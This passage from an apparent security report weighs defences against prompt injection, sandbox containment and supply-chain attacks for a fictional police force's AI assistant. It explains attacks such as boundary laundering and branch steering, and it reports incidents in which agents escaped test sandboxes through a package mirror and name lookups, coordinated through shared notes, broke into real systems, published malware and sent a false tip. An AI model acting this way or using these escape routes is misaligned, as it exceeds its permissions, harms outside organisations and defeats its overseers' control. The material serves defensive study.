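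Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because the text loses its untrusted status when it passes from one agent to another. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every team in which one agent calls another can fail this way if any of its tools returns untrusted data.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two inputs. Instructions go in one, and anything that came from a tool goes in the other, which the receiving planner can't read. The interpreter refuses to run a request that mixes the two. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks for each model and each level of protection:

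| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Every attack that beat ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering. The researchers also repeated the OMNI-LEAK attack on a team whose agents each ran ordinary CaMeL. It failed in all five trials, but five trials are too few to rule out a fairly high success rate.

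The attacks in this benchmark didn't adapt to the defence, so its scores of zero have the weakness that Nasr and colleagues criticised. GPT-5.5 scored zero even without protection, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity. Multi-CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, because the argument from design doesn't depend on how cleverly an attacker writes.

That argument assumes the interpreter tracks every dependency, but the current one doesn't. For example, a program might set "armed" to "no" and change it to "yes" only if a tip mentions a gun. If the tip doesn't, the value stays "no" and may keep a trusted label, even though it depends on the tip. Multi-CaMeL inherits this gap from CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of Python, the language the planner writes in, make it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

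Much of the research also comes from a small group. Ilia Shumailov, for example, co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and the original CaMeL paper. The overlap doesn't make the results wrong, but a police force should give extra weight to tests by people with no connection to the design.

### The tasks that CaMeL loses

CaMeL's planner has to write the full program before the agent reads any records. If a witness statement mentions a second address, the agent can search for it only if the program already allows for that possibility, whereas an ordinary agent can decide to search after reading the statement.

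Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much these defenses reduce task completion, using 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. With those two models, a team of agents under multi-CaMeL fails about one more task in seven than a team without CaMeL.

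Most of the lost tasks needed an action that became clear only after a tool returned its result. Some failures were harder to notice. When an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates, and the coordinating agent's program continued without checking. In police work, a detective who asked about Tuesday's burglaries could get an answer about Wednesday's, with no sign of the error.

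The loss of performance is greater when an agent works through a screen, clicking and typing as a person would. A force might want such an agent if its records system is too old to have a proper connector. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this work by having the planner write a program with a branch for every situation it can predict. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Even so, the protected agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected ones.

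The extra branches also give an attacker more paths to exploit. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, false content makes the agent take a branch that the plan already contains. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices. Possible safeguards include comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check, but the researchers devised attacks that exposed the limits of both.

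Branch steering, in which an attacker controls which branch of an assistant's plan runs, can happen without a screen. If the plan tells the assistant to alert an armed unit when a tip mentions a weapon, and otherwise to file the tip, whoever writes the tip can choose the outcome by mentioning a weapon or leaving it out.

### Six design patterns

Some tasks can use a simpler design than CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent for a limited job. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

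| Pattern | How a police force might use it | What it gives up | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one of 20 fixed searches, and the result goes straight to the officer | Summaries, and any search that nobody prepared | Mislead the officer who reads it |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any record | Steps that depend on what the records contain | Change what goes into those calls, such as the wording of a report |
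| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each tip and answers only whether it mentions a white van | Connections between one tip and another | Get its own tip wrongly included or left out |
| Dual LLM | A planner handles what a quarantined model extracts without reading it | Plans that respond to the text | Change the extracted values |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Steps that nobody foresaw | Change values, or steer between existing branches |
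| Context minimisation | The software deletes the officer's request once it has become a database query | Answers that fit the exact wording of the request | Act through the search results |

Context minimisation is the only one of these defences aimed mainly at hostile text in the user's own request. It would help when a detective pastes in a suspect's message, provided the resulting query is harmless.

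Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten imaginary products, including an agent that answers questions by querying databases. In the safer version, the model writes the query and the code to analyse the results, but never receives the results. Text planted in the database therefore can't reach the model. The agent can still count burglaries by month and draw a chart, but if half the dates are missing, it can't notice and try another query.

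They report no success rates for attacks or tasks, so the argument for each pattern depends on reasoning about its design. That reasoning is strong for the simplest patterns. A model that never receives a tip can't follow instructions in it, and a supplier can prove this to a buyer much more easily than it can prove that a model is hard to fool.

### Rules inside the database

CaMeL attaches its labels while the agent works. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose that the database itself keep the labels and enforce the rules for every agent connected to it. Their system, FlowGuard, adds each rule to a query before the database runs it.

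To block prompt injection, FlowGuard removes any query result that draws on a database row whose text nobody has checked. Each row has a mark showing whether someone has checked its text, and new text from users and agents starts out unchecked. The agent can still write any query, which gives it more freedom than a fixed template would.

Under this rule, a police force's assistant couldn't read a new tip or witness statement until somebody had checked it. It also couldn't give a detective a total, such as the number of burglaries last year, if a single row was unchecked, even though a plain number can't contain an instruction.

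Clearing the text is also the hard part. Summers and colleagues suggest checks such as having a user validate the text or searching it for forbidden character patterns. An automatic check of free text has the same weakness as the filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated, and human checkers would have to read every tip. The rule works much better for structured fields, because software can reliably reject anything in the wrong format.

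FlowGuard can also restrict changes to records. A police force could require every new warrant to have the status "awaiting confirmation" before it becomes "active", and the database would reject an agent's attempt to skip that step.

On a set of standard test queries, enforcing a rule about the minimum number of rows behind a result added almost no time in most cases. Summers and colleagues did not run this test on the rule against prompt injection, and they measured neither attacks stopped nor tasks completed. They also leave open how to track information across several queries and other tools. An agent might read a record, save a summary elsewhere and then retrieve the summary, so the label has to stay with the information at each step.

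### When the attacker simply asks

Someone can also get information out of an agent without hiding any instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies people who persuade an agent to disclose information through what looks like ordinary work. In one attack, a man shares a document listing several possible facts about someone and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. If a violent man listed four possible addresses for his ex-wife, the agent would reveal the right one by deleting the other three, without writing anything itself.

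The FlowSeal defence uses information flow control. It labels sensitive records with their owner and tracks which ones the agent has read. When the agent tries to write or send something, software outside the model checks the destination. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the message with the protected records and either clears or blocks it.

| Attack | Leaked with a prompt-based defence | Leaked with FlowSeal |
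|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent to fill in part of a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Asking it to delete false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Making the request in one channel and collecting the answer in another | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The comparison defence tells the agent to check the requester's identity and get consent before disclosing anything. An agent using FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% completed with the best alternative.

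FlowSeal's agent did much worse when sharing was the right thing to do. In a test where the data's owner would agree if asked, it shared the records only 32.7% of the time, while agents under the other defences did so 61% to 86% of the time. It also asked for consent less often. Police forces have to share information with prosecutors, courts and social services, so a system that fails to share two times out of three could also put people at risk.

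FlowSeal also isn't a complete alternative to CaMeL, because Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from the attacks it has to withstand. This is a problem for police because the separate model that checks outgoing messages has to read the protected records, which may include statements and messages that a suspect wrote. An attacker might plant text there to fool the checker. When the researchers replaced the checker with a rule that cleared everything, leaks in the shared-document attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. A rule that blocked everything limited leaks to 1.3%, but the agent then completed none of the harmless tasks.

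### False statements and wrong labels

None of these systems can verify whether a tip is true. If a stranger writes that a man keeps a gun by his front door, an accurate summary of the case will mention the gun. This can happen without any attempt to attack the assistant. CaMeL already tracks sources, so it could label the sentence for the detective as coming from an unverified tip. But almost every case file contains text from outsiders, so these warnings would appear in almost every summary, and officers would soon stop reading them.

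The labels also have to be right. Text from the tip line is easy to label as untrusted, but if an officer copies a paragraph from a tip into a report, the records system will normally show the officer as its author. Records from other forces may arrive with no labels at all. A cautious force could treat all free text as untrusted, but then many more actions would need approval. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden. Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and Willison worries that users who constantly have to approve actions will end up approving everything.

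### Choosing between flexibility and guarantees

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. A police force that wants an assistant to follow any lead through any record has to accept that hostile text may sometimes redirect it. To guarantee that this won't happen, the force has to decide in advance what the assistant may do with what it reads.

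The fictional force could use different designs for different tasks, such as map-reduce for sorting tips overnight and an action selector for routine vehicle checks. An open-ended investigation needs a more flexible agent, so the force would have to rely on tight permissions there, giving the agent read-only access and no way to send anything out.

The case for a fixed plan is stronger when a tool can do more harm. If an agent can edit warrants, failing one more task in seven is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping strangers from adding edits to its plan. The tradeoff is harder to justify for a read-only search whose results go only to the detective who asked. In that case, CaMeL would mostly prevent searches the detective didn't request, and it wouldn't stop a misleading summary.

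Better models may make CaMeL less necessary because they resist hostile text better, but they may also reduce its drawbacks because they write better plans.

Suppliers may call either family of defences "prompt injection protection". A buyer can tell them apart by asking whether any model that reads tips or records also chooses the next tool call. If one does, the protection depends on that model's judgement, and the buyer should ask for results from testers who knew how the defence worked and had time to adapt their attacks.

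## Containing the agent's software and network connections

If a hostile tip redirects the fictional force's assistant, the damage depends on what the assistant's software can reach. The software runs on a computer with files, passwords and network connections, and containment keeps a hijacked agent's access to these as limited as possible. The usual methods are a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a running program can reach, and egress control, which limits where a system may send data or open connections.

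The fictional assistant can't write and run its own code, so it is easier to contain than a coding agent. But its software opens email attachments from strangers, and a flaw in its PDF reader could let an attached file run code. An intruder who got in this way would control the machine directly, even if the model was good at resisting hostile text.

### A separate machine for each task

The strictest arrangement is to run each task in a new virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and delete the machine when the task ends. Containers also keep programs apart and use fewer computing resources, but they share the core of one operating system, so a flaw in that core can expose all of them.

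Deleting the machine prevents one task from affecting the next. Otherwise, an attachment the assistant opened while sorting tips on Monday could leave behind a program that copies a detective's search results on Tuesday.

If every action runs on a new machine that takes 10 seconds to start, the average officer waits an extra 50 seconds a day. The force could shorten the wait by using one machine for all the actions in a request. A bigger drawback is that the assistant keeps no memory between tasks. The force can save the assistant's notes elsewhere, but they may contain the hostile text.

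To check this layer, a reviewer can save a harmless marker file during one task and search for it during the next.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

A master credential, which opens a whole database or can create other credentials, shouldn't be anywhere on the agent's machine. A separate program, often called a broker, can hold it and attach it to requests that pass its checks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks the outside companies that test its models to keep access keys out of the test environment in the same way.

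An intruder who takes over the sandbox can still send requests through the broker until the task ends, but can't copy the password and use it later from another computer. However, the broker itself becomes a target, and when it breaks down, 2,000 officers can't use their assistant.

A reviewer can search the machine's files, settings and memory for passwords and tokens, then try each one from a different computer to check that none of them works.

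### A gateway in front of each database

A gateway is a program on its own machine that receives every request to a database and passes on only those that meet its rules. It can enforce query templates, quotas and identity checks. If these controls ran on the agent's machine instead, an intruder there could switch them off.

The gateway also lets the force block the assistant's access to the records without blocking officers' access. But somebody has to write the rules for each database and revise them whenever officers need a new kind of search.

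A reviewer should first try to connect to the database directly from the sandbox, which should fail. The reviewer should then run tests through the gateway, such as requesting the gang file as a traffic officer or asking for more than 200 records in an hour.

The gateway has access that the agent lacks, so a flaw in it could give an intruder that access. The gateway should do only one job and have no internet connection.

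### Approved destinations

Most networks let a machine connect to any outside address unless a rule forbids it. Good egress control instead blocks all outbound connections except those to a short list of approved destinations. A hijacked agent then can't send records to an attacker's server or fetch further instructions from it.

The fictional force needs only one entry on the approved list, the model's supplier, and none if it runs the model itself. But link previews, web searches and automatic updates will stop working, and staff will ask for exceptions. Each exception permits everything that anyone can do at that destination. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, the stolen data could leave through a Teams service on the approved list.

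Reviewers should test this layer from inside the sandbox by trying to reach several unapproved addresses, because a settings file shows only what somebody intended. The force should repeat the test after every update, since an update can reopen a connection.

### Connections that are easy to miss

A force may block web traffic and email and still leave other ways out:

| Connection | What the agent's machine uses it for | How it can become an exit |
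|---|---|---|
| Name lookups | Turning a website's name into a numerical address | The lookup passes the name to outside servers, and a name can contain data |
| Internal services | Converting documents, reporting faults | The service may have internet access that the agent lacks |
| Package mirrors | Installing software from an internal copy of a public library | The mirror downloads its packages from the internet |
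| Shared storage | Keeping files that several programs need | Another program with wider access may read and pass on what the agent writes |

A woman's home address would fit into a single name lookup, so a limit on the volume of traffic wouldn't catch it.

The force can close most of these routes with modest effort. The assistant's software needs only a few fixed addresses, which staff can enter in its settings, so its machine doesn't need to look up outside names. Staff can install software when they build the machine and then disconnect the mirror, although security updates will then require a new build. Each task can have its own storage, which the force deletes along with the machine.

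If the agent must keep access to an internal service, the reviewer should list what that service can reach. If the service can connect to the internet, the agent may be able to do so through it.

### Separation from the rest of the network

The agent's machines should be on their own part of the network, where they can reach the gateway and the broker but not officers' computers, the email server or the backups. An intruder who escapes from the sandbox then has few other machines to attack.

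Putting the agent on a separate, firewalled part of the network takes extra equipment and someone to manage it, which is hard for a small department whose computers all share one network. It can also break old software designed to run with everything on the same network. A reviewer can scan the network from the agent's machine and compare the devices that respond with the short list of devices the agent is supposed to reach. The reviewer should also confirm that no login available to the agent can change the firewall.

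### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in these tests escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

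OpenAI intended to isolate the test runs from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. Each run had its own container, and agents that needed software got it from an internal package mirror. OpenAI had given the mirror internet access so that it could download packages, and assumed agents could use that access for nothing else. But the agents found previously unknown flaws in the mirror and used them to reach the internet.

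They also left notes for one another in the mirror, where other agents picked up discoveries and requests for help. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents didn't need to exploit a flaw to leave the first notes, because many of the runs shared one login to the mirror.

Between 10 and 13 July, agents used credentials found online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for its live service. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines. Other agents returned to OpenAI's network and had administrator access to one of its research clusters by 19 July. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

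Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. An OpenAI team had noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. In late June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After the mirror crashed on 4 July, OpenAI removed the shared login, blocked the route it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way out through the same service, which OpenAI had left connected.

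OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. It is also:

- limiting outbound traffic to a tightly controlled list of destinations
- isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services
- preventing programs from altering their own network limits
- adding two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster

The two layers give much more protection if they really are separate. Suppose each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an intruder can use. The chance that both layers fail is 1 in 10,000 if the flaws are independent, but it may be close to 1 in 100 if both layers depend on the same firewall software.

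### The September training run

On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published these plans, an agent in one of its training runs evaded a filter on name lookups and sent a query to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India story *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI meant to keep the agent away from such services, but a filter on lookups doesn't block the connection itself. Blocking the connection takes a separate rule. OpenAI presumably assumed that the agent couldn't reach a site whose name it couldn't look up.

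OpenAI stopped that training run. It also announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

The agent reached only a chatbot. Because a chatbot accepts any text sent to it, this would be as much of a leak for a police force as an unapproved email.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

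The models were supposed to attack fictional companies inside a sealed environment that an outside partner, Irregular, had built. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had noticed. The models therefore didn't need to defeat any barrier to reach the internet.

In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it recognised the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords.

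Telling the models that they were offline made things worse, because it led them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording is still only an instruction, but it isn't false if the model turns out to have access.

Neither Anthropic nor the two affected organisations it managed to contact had noticed the break-ins when they happened. One break-in, in April, went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The first review also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. All four incidents occurred in environments from the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned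 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testing partners to:

- block internet access by default and allow only the connection to the model
- verify this before every evaluation
- have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs begin
- confirm that the task has a solution
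- monitor runs as they happen and end any that go out of bounds

Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks apparent escape attempts before the tool call runs. When the company checked its recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox, but it found several configuration mistakes that models had used. None of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

### Agents with permission to use the web

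Containment is harder when an agent needs the web for its work. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it access.

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description in the area at the time. Anthropic was having it practise tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out filling in forms.

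The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police found no sign of a break-in, and that Anthropic ended the automated process and added another check for future tests. A gateway that let the agent read pages but blocked form submissions would have stopped the tip without depending on the instructions.

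Blocking forms wouldn't be enough to stop an agent with access to records from leaking them. In the Notion attack, the agent sent out stolen text just by opening a web address that contained it.

OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had also targeted US government websites. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) names the Census Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Department of Education. The Census Bureau and the SEC publish a great deal of data, so access to their data doesn't necessarily mean a break-in. The attempt to hack the Department of Education's website is more serious.

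If OpenAI had let these agents use the web, it was wrong to assume they would use it only for permitted work. If it hadn't, the egress controls failed first. The Associated Press tied OpenAI's September pause to these summer incidents rather than to the training run that got past the lookup filter. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

### Which layers would have helped

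The companies' accounts support some rough judgements about three of the incidents:

| Layer | Hugging Face incident | September training run | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machine for each task | Hardly, because the agents met in a service outside their machines | Probably not | No |
| Credentials outside the sandbox | Partly, by removing the shared login but not the flaws | Probably not | No |
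| Egress control | Probably, if it also limited the package mirror's own traffic | Yes, if it blocked connections as well as lookups | Yes |
| Separate network | Partly, by making OpenAI's research cluster harder to reach | Probably not | No |

Egress control looks most effective, partly because all three incidents involved agents reaching outside systems. None shows how well a gateway in front of the operator's own records would work. Using a new machine for each task also looks less effective in these incidents than it would in a police force, where its main purpose is to keep one officer's work from contaminating another's.

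### Laboratory tests and police work

A police assistant is much less likely to break out than the agents in these incidents. In the security tests, the companies told the models to attack something and switched off safeguards that customers normally get. They also repeated the tests many thousands of times. In experiments it describes as preliminary, OpenAI later found that the software and standing instructions its customers get could reduce an agent's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold.

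In other respects the police force is worse off. A test agent had to cross the internet to find sensitive data, but the fictional assistant starts with access to 4 million records. It also reads some text written by strangers and stays connected for years. The force should worry more about a connection that somebody left open, as in Anthropic's case, than about an ingenious escape. That mistake was also easier to detect, since trying once to load a public web page from inside the environment would have revealed it.

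The incidents also suggest that an agent needs an acceptable way to fail. The test behind the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes. Agents also joined in more often when OpenAI let them work longer. A police assistant also gets impossible tasks, such as a request for a record that a court has sealed. Its instructions should let it report that it can't find the record, and its software should stop it after a fixed number of attempts.

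A police force that buys a hosted agent depends on the supplier's sandbox, much as Anthropic depended on Irregular's. The force usually can't run its own tests there, so the contract should require the supplier to test outbound connections before launch and after each change, and to hand over the results. If the supplier won't agree, the force should assume that the agent has internet access and decide on that basis which records the agent may see.

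### What official guidance asks for

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* is the guidance that best fits a police force. Cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released it jointly as non-binding advice. The US National Security Agency announced it on 30 April (NSA, 2026), and the US civilian cyber security agency did so the next day (CISA, 2026).

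A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, says the guidance recommends building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks. Another summary, *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption* (2026), gives a stricter version, in which organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

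Under the "only" wording, a police force's agent shouldn't search criminal records at all, even with read-only access. Under the "start with" wording, the force could begin with an assistant that answers questions about published policies, then connect it to records after showing that the controls work. Either way, the fictional force would go against the guidance if it connected its assistant to all 4 million records on the first day.

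The most detailed advice on containment is a list of ten practices that CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published on 16 October 2026. It uses "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because a presidential order in September required federal agencies to change the term.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists technical controls that include least privilege, single-use machines and a strict list of approved destinations behind a monitored gateway. Operators should expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should test the controls before relying on them and place canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something out of bounds. After an incident, operators should check that the list of approved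 destinations still works before restarting agents.

These practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, although they may also apply to those that deploy them. They concern "control incidents", in which an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do. Actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor do not count, because an attacker gave the instruction. These are a police force's two main worries about its assistant, and the same technical controls would help with both.

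In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that the practices neglect the organisations whose systems agents act on, such as Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms. He also criticises the recommended monitoring for leaving out the logins and access tokens that a deployed agent works through. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the omission matters for a police force because an agent appears in the records database's activity mainly as a login.

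NIST is also preparing control overlays for AI. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay is a set of security controls adapted from a general baseline to suit a particular kind of system. Overlays for agents could eventually give police auditors a checklist. But NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page last updated on 20 October 2026, lists the overlays for single agents and for teams of agents only as proposals. The only outline available there for review covers predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. If a supplier claims that its agent complies with NIST's agent overlay, the force should ask which document it means.

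Work on agents' identities is also at an early stage. In a draft, NIST proposes that organisations treat each agent as an identifiable entity instead of letting it run anonymously on a shared login, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST also asks industry and government how to issue and revoke agents' credentials, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. A police force that connects an agent now has to settle those questions itself.

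## Keeping malicious code from entering and spreading

Sandboxes and network limits work best when the force knows what software is running inside them. But an assistant's software changes with every update, and much of it is written by programmers neither the force nor its supplier has met.

Harmful code or instructions can enter and spread in three ways. The agent's software can include a poisoned package or connector. The agent can write harmful code itself, or approve someone else's. It can also pass hostile instructions to other agents through the records, messages or stored memory they share.

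### Poisoned connectors

Programmers build most software partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A package usually depends on other packages, so installing one can bring in hundreds that the programmer didn't choose. Many of the connectors that link AI agents to other services are also packages. Connectors often follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and those that do are called MCP servers.

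In September 2025, Koi Security found what The Hacker News (2025) describes as the first malicious MCP server in real use. It was an npm package called postmark-mcp, a copy of the official connector for the email-sending service Postmark. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, contained one extra line of code that sent the publisher a blind copy of every email that passed through the connector.

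According to Koi Security, the first 15 versions of the package worked flawlessly, so a buyer who tested any of them would have found nothing wrong. Koi also says developers came to rely on the package every day, but they can't have done so for long, because The Hacker News dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious version.

The package had 1,643 downloads in total. Reports that it affected about 300 organisations come from an estimate by Koi's co-founder, described in Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025). He assumed 1,500 downloads a week, with 20% in use, and 10 to 50 emails a day from each organisation. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, but nobody has counted the victims.

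If a police force had used this connector, most defences against hostile text would not have helped, because the attack did not depend on fooling the model. The agent had permission to send email, and the stolen copy left through the same mail service as the original, which would have been an approved destination. A rule in the mail service that allowed only approved recipients would have stopped it. The publisher has since deleted the package from npm, but that does not remove it from machines that already have it. To remove it, the force would first have to know it was there, and Koi's co-founder says in IT Pro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* that connectors tend to be missing from inventories and to skip supplier checks.

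Criminals have since put more work into making malicious code look legitimate. UpGuard, a security company, describes a case from February 2026 in which an established malware operation spent three months building five fake developer accounts around a copied connector for the Oura Ring, a health tracker. It then submitted the copy to a legitimate directory of MCP servers. The copy worked like the original but also stole browser passwords and cloud logins. In April, the OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, recorded similar lookalikes that researchers had observed over four months. Neither source gives the number of victims.

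### The Shai-Hulud worm

A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself. Shai-Hulud, named after the sandworms in the *Dune* novels, spreads through npm packages:

1. A developer installs an infected package, and the hidden code runs.
2. The code searches the developer's machine for passwords and access tokens.
3. It sends them to the attacker and also posts them in a public folder on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
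4. It logs in to npm as the developer, adds itself to the developer's other packages and publishes new versions.

Anyone who installs one of those new versions starts the cycle again.

GitHub, which like npm is owned by Microsoft, learned of the worm on 14 September 2025 and traced it to one package maintainer's compromised account, according to The Record's *CISA urges orgs to review software after ‘Shai-Hulud’ supply chain compromise*. Two days later, Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages, which briefly included some from CrowdStrike. By 23 September, the worm had infected more than 500 packages, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025).

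A second wave began on 21 November 2025. BeyondMachines (2025) reports that it used more than 350 maintainers' accounts and went undetected for three days. According to IT Pro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’*, the group behind the worm published its source code in May 2026, so anyone can now build a variant. A large campaign called ChainDrop followed on 4 August. The attackers took over the account of a keyv maintainer. Keyv is a storage package with over 600 million downloads a month.

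| Wave | Start | Infected packages | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2025 | Over 500 | GitHub received a report on 14 September |
| Second | 21 November 2025 | 492 to 1,000, depending on the source | After three days |
| ChainDrop | 4 August 2026 | 444, in 1,381 versions | An automated monitor raised an alert the same day |

These figures count packages, not infected machines. The number of infected machines could be far higher, or far lower if few people installed the bad versions. Similarly, the reported two billion monthly downloads of ChainDrop's packages show how popular the packages normally are, not how often the bad versions were downloaded.

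ChainDrop also used AI coding tools. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) found that the malware collected logins for several AI services and planted settings files in the projects it could reach. If a developer then started a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in one of these projects, the settings file ran the malware without the developer having to install anything.

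A police force may never install an npm package, but the supplier of its assistant probably installs hundreds. If the worm reached the machine where the supplier builds its connector, attackers could steal the logins stored there and perhaps publish a poisoned update to every force that uses the product.

### Harmful code that agents write

The clearest case of an agent writing harmful code that reached strangers is the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published during Anthropic's security tests. The model's task was to break into a fictional company. It found instructions telling the company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist, so it wrote a malicious package with that name for the company's computers to install.

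The registry was the real PyPI, because the test machines were online by mistake. To open an account, the model needed an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It couldn't get a free number or the money to buy one, but it finally found an email provider that didn't require one. Anthropic comments that a human tester facing these obstacles would probably have realized that the exercise had gone too far. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it convinced itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

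The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security software removed it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Machines that test suspicious code therefore need to be sandboxed too, with no useful credentials on them.

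Anthropic learned where the package had come from only in late July, when it reviewed its old test runs.

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during one of its own tests. It had run one security challenge 122 times with several models, and it counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents created fake GitHub identities, sent deceptive emails and tried to win over maintainers of open-source software.

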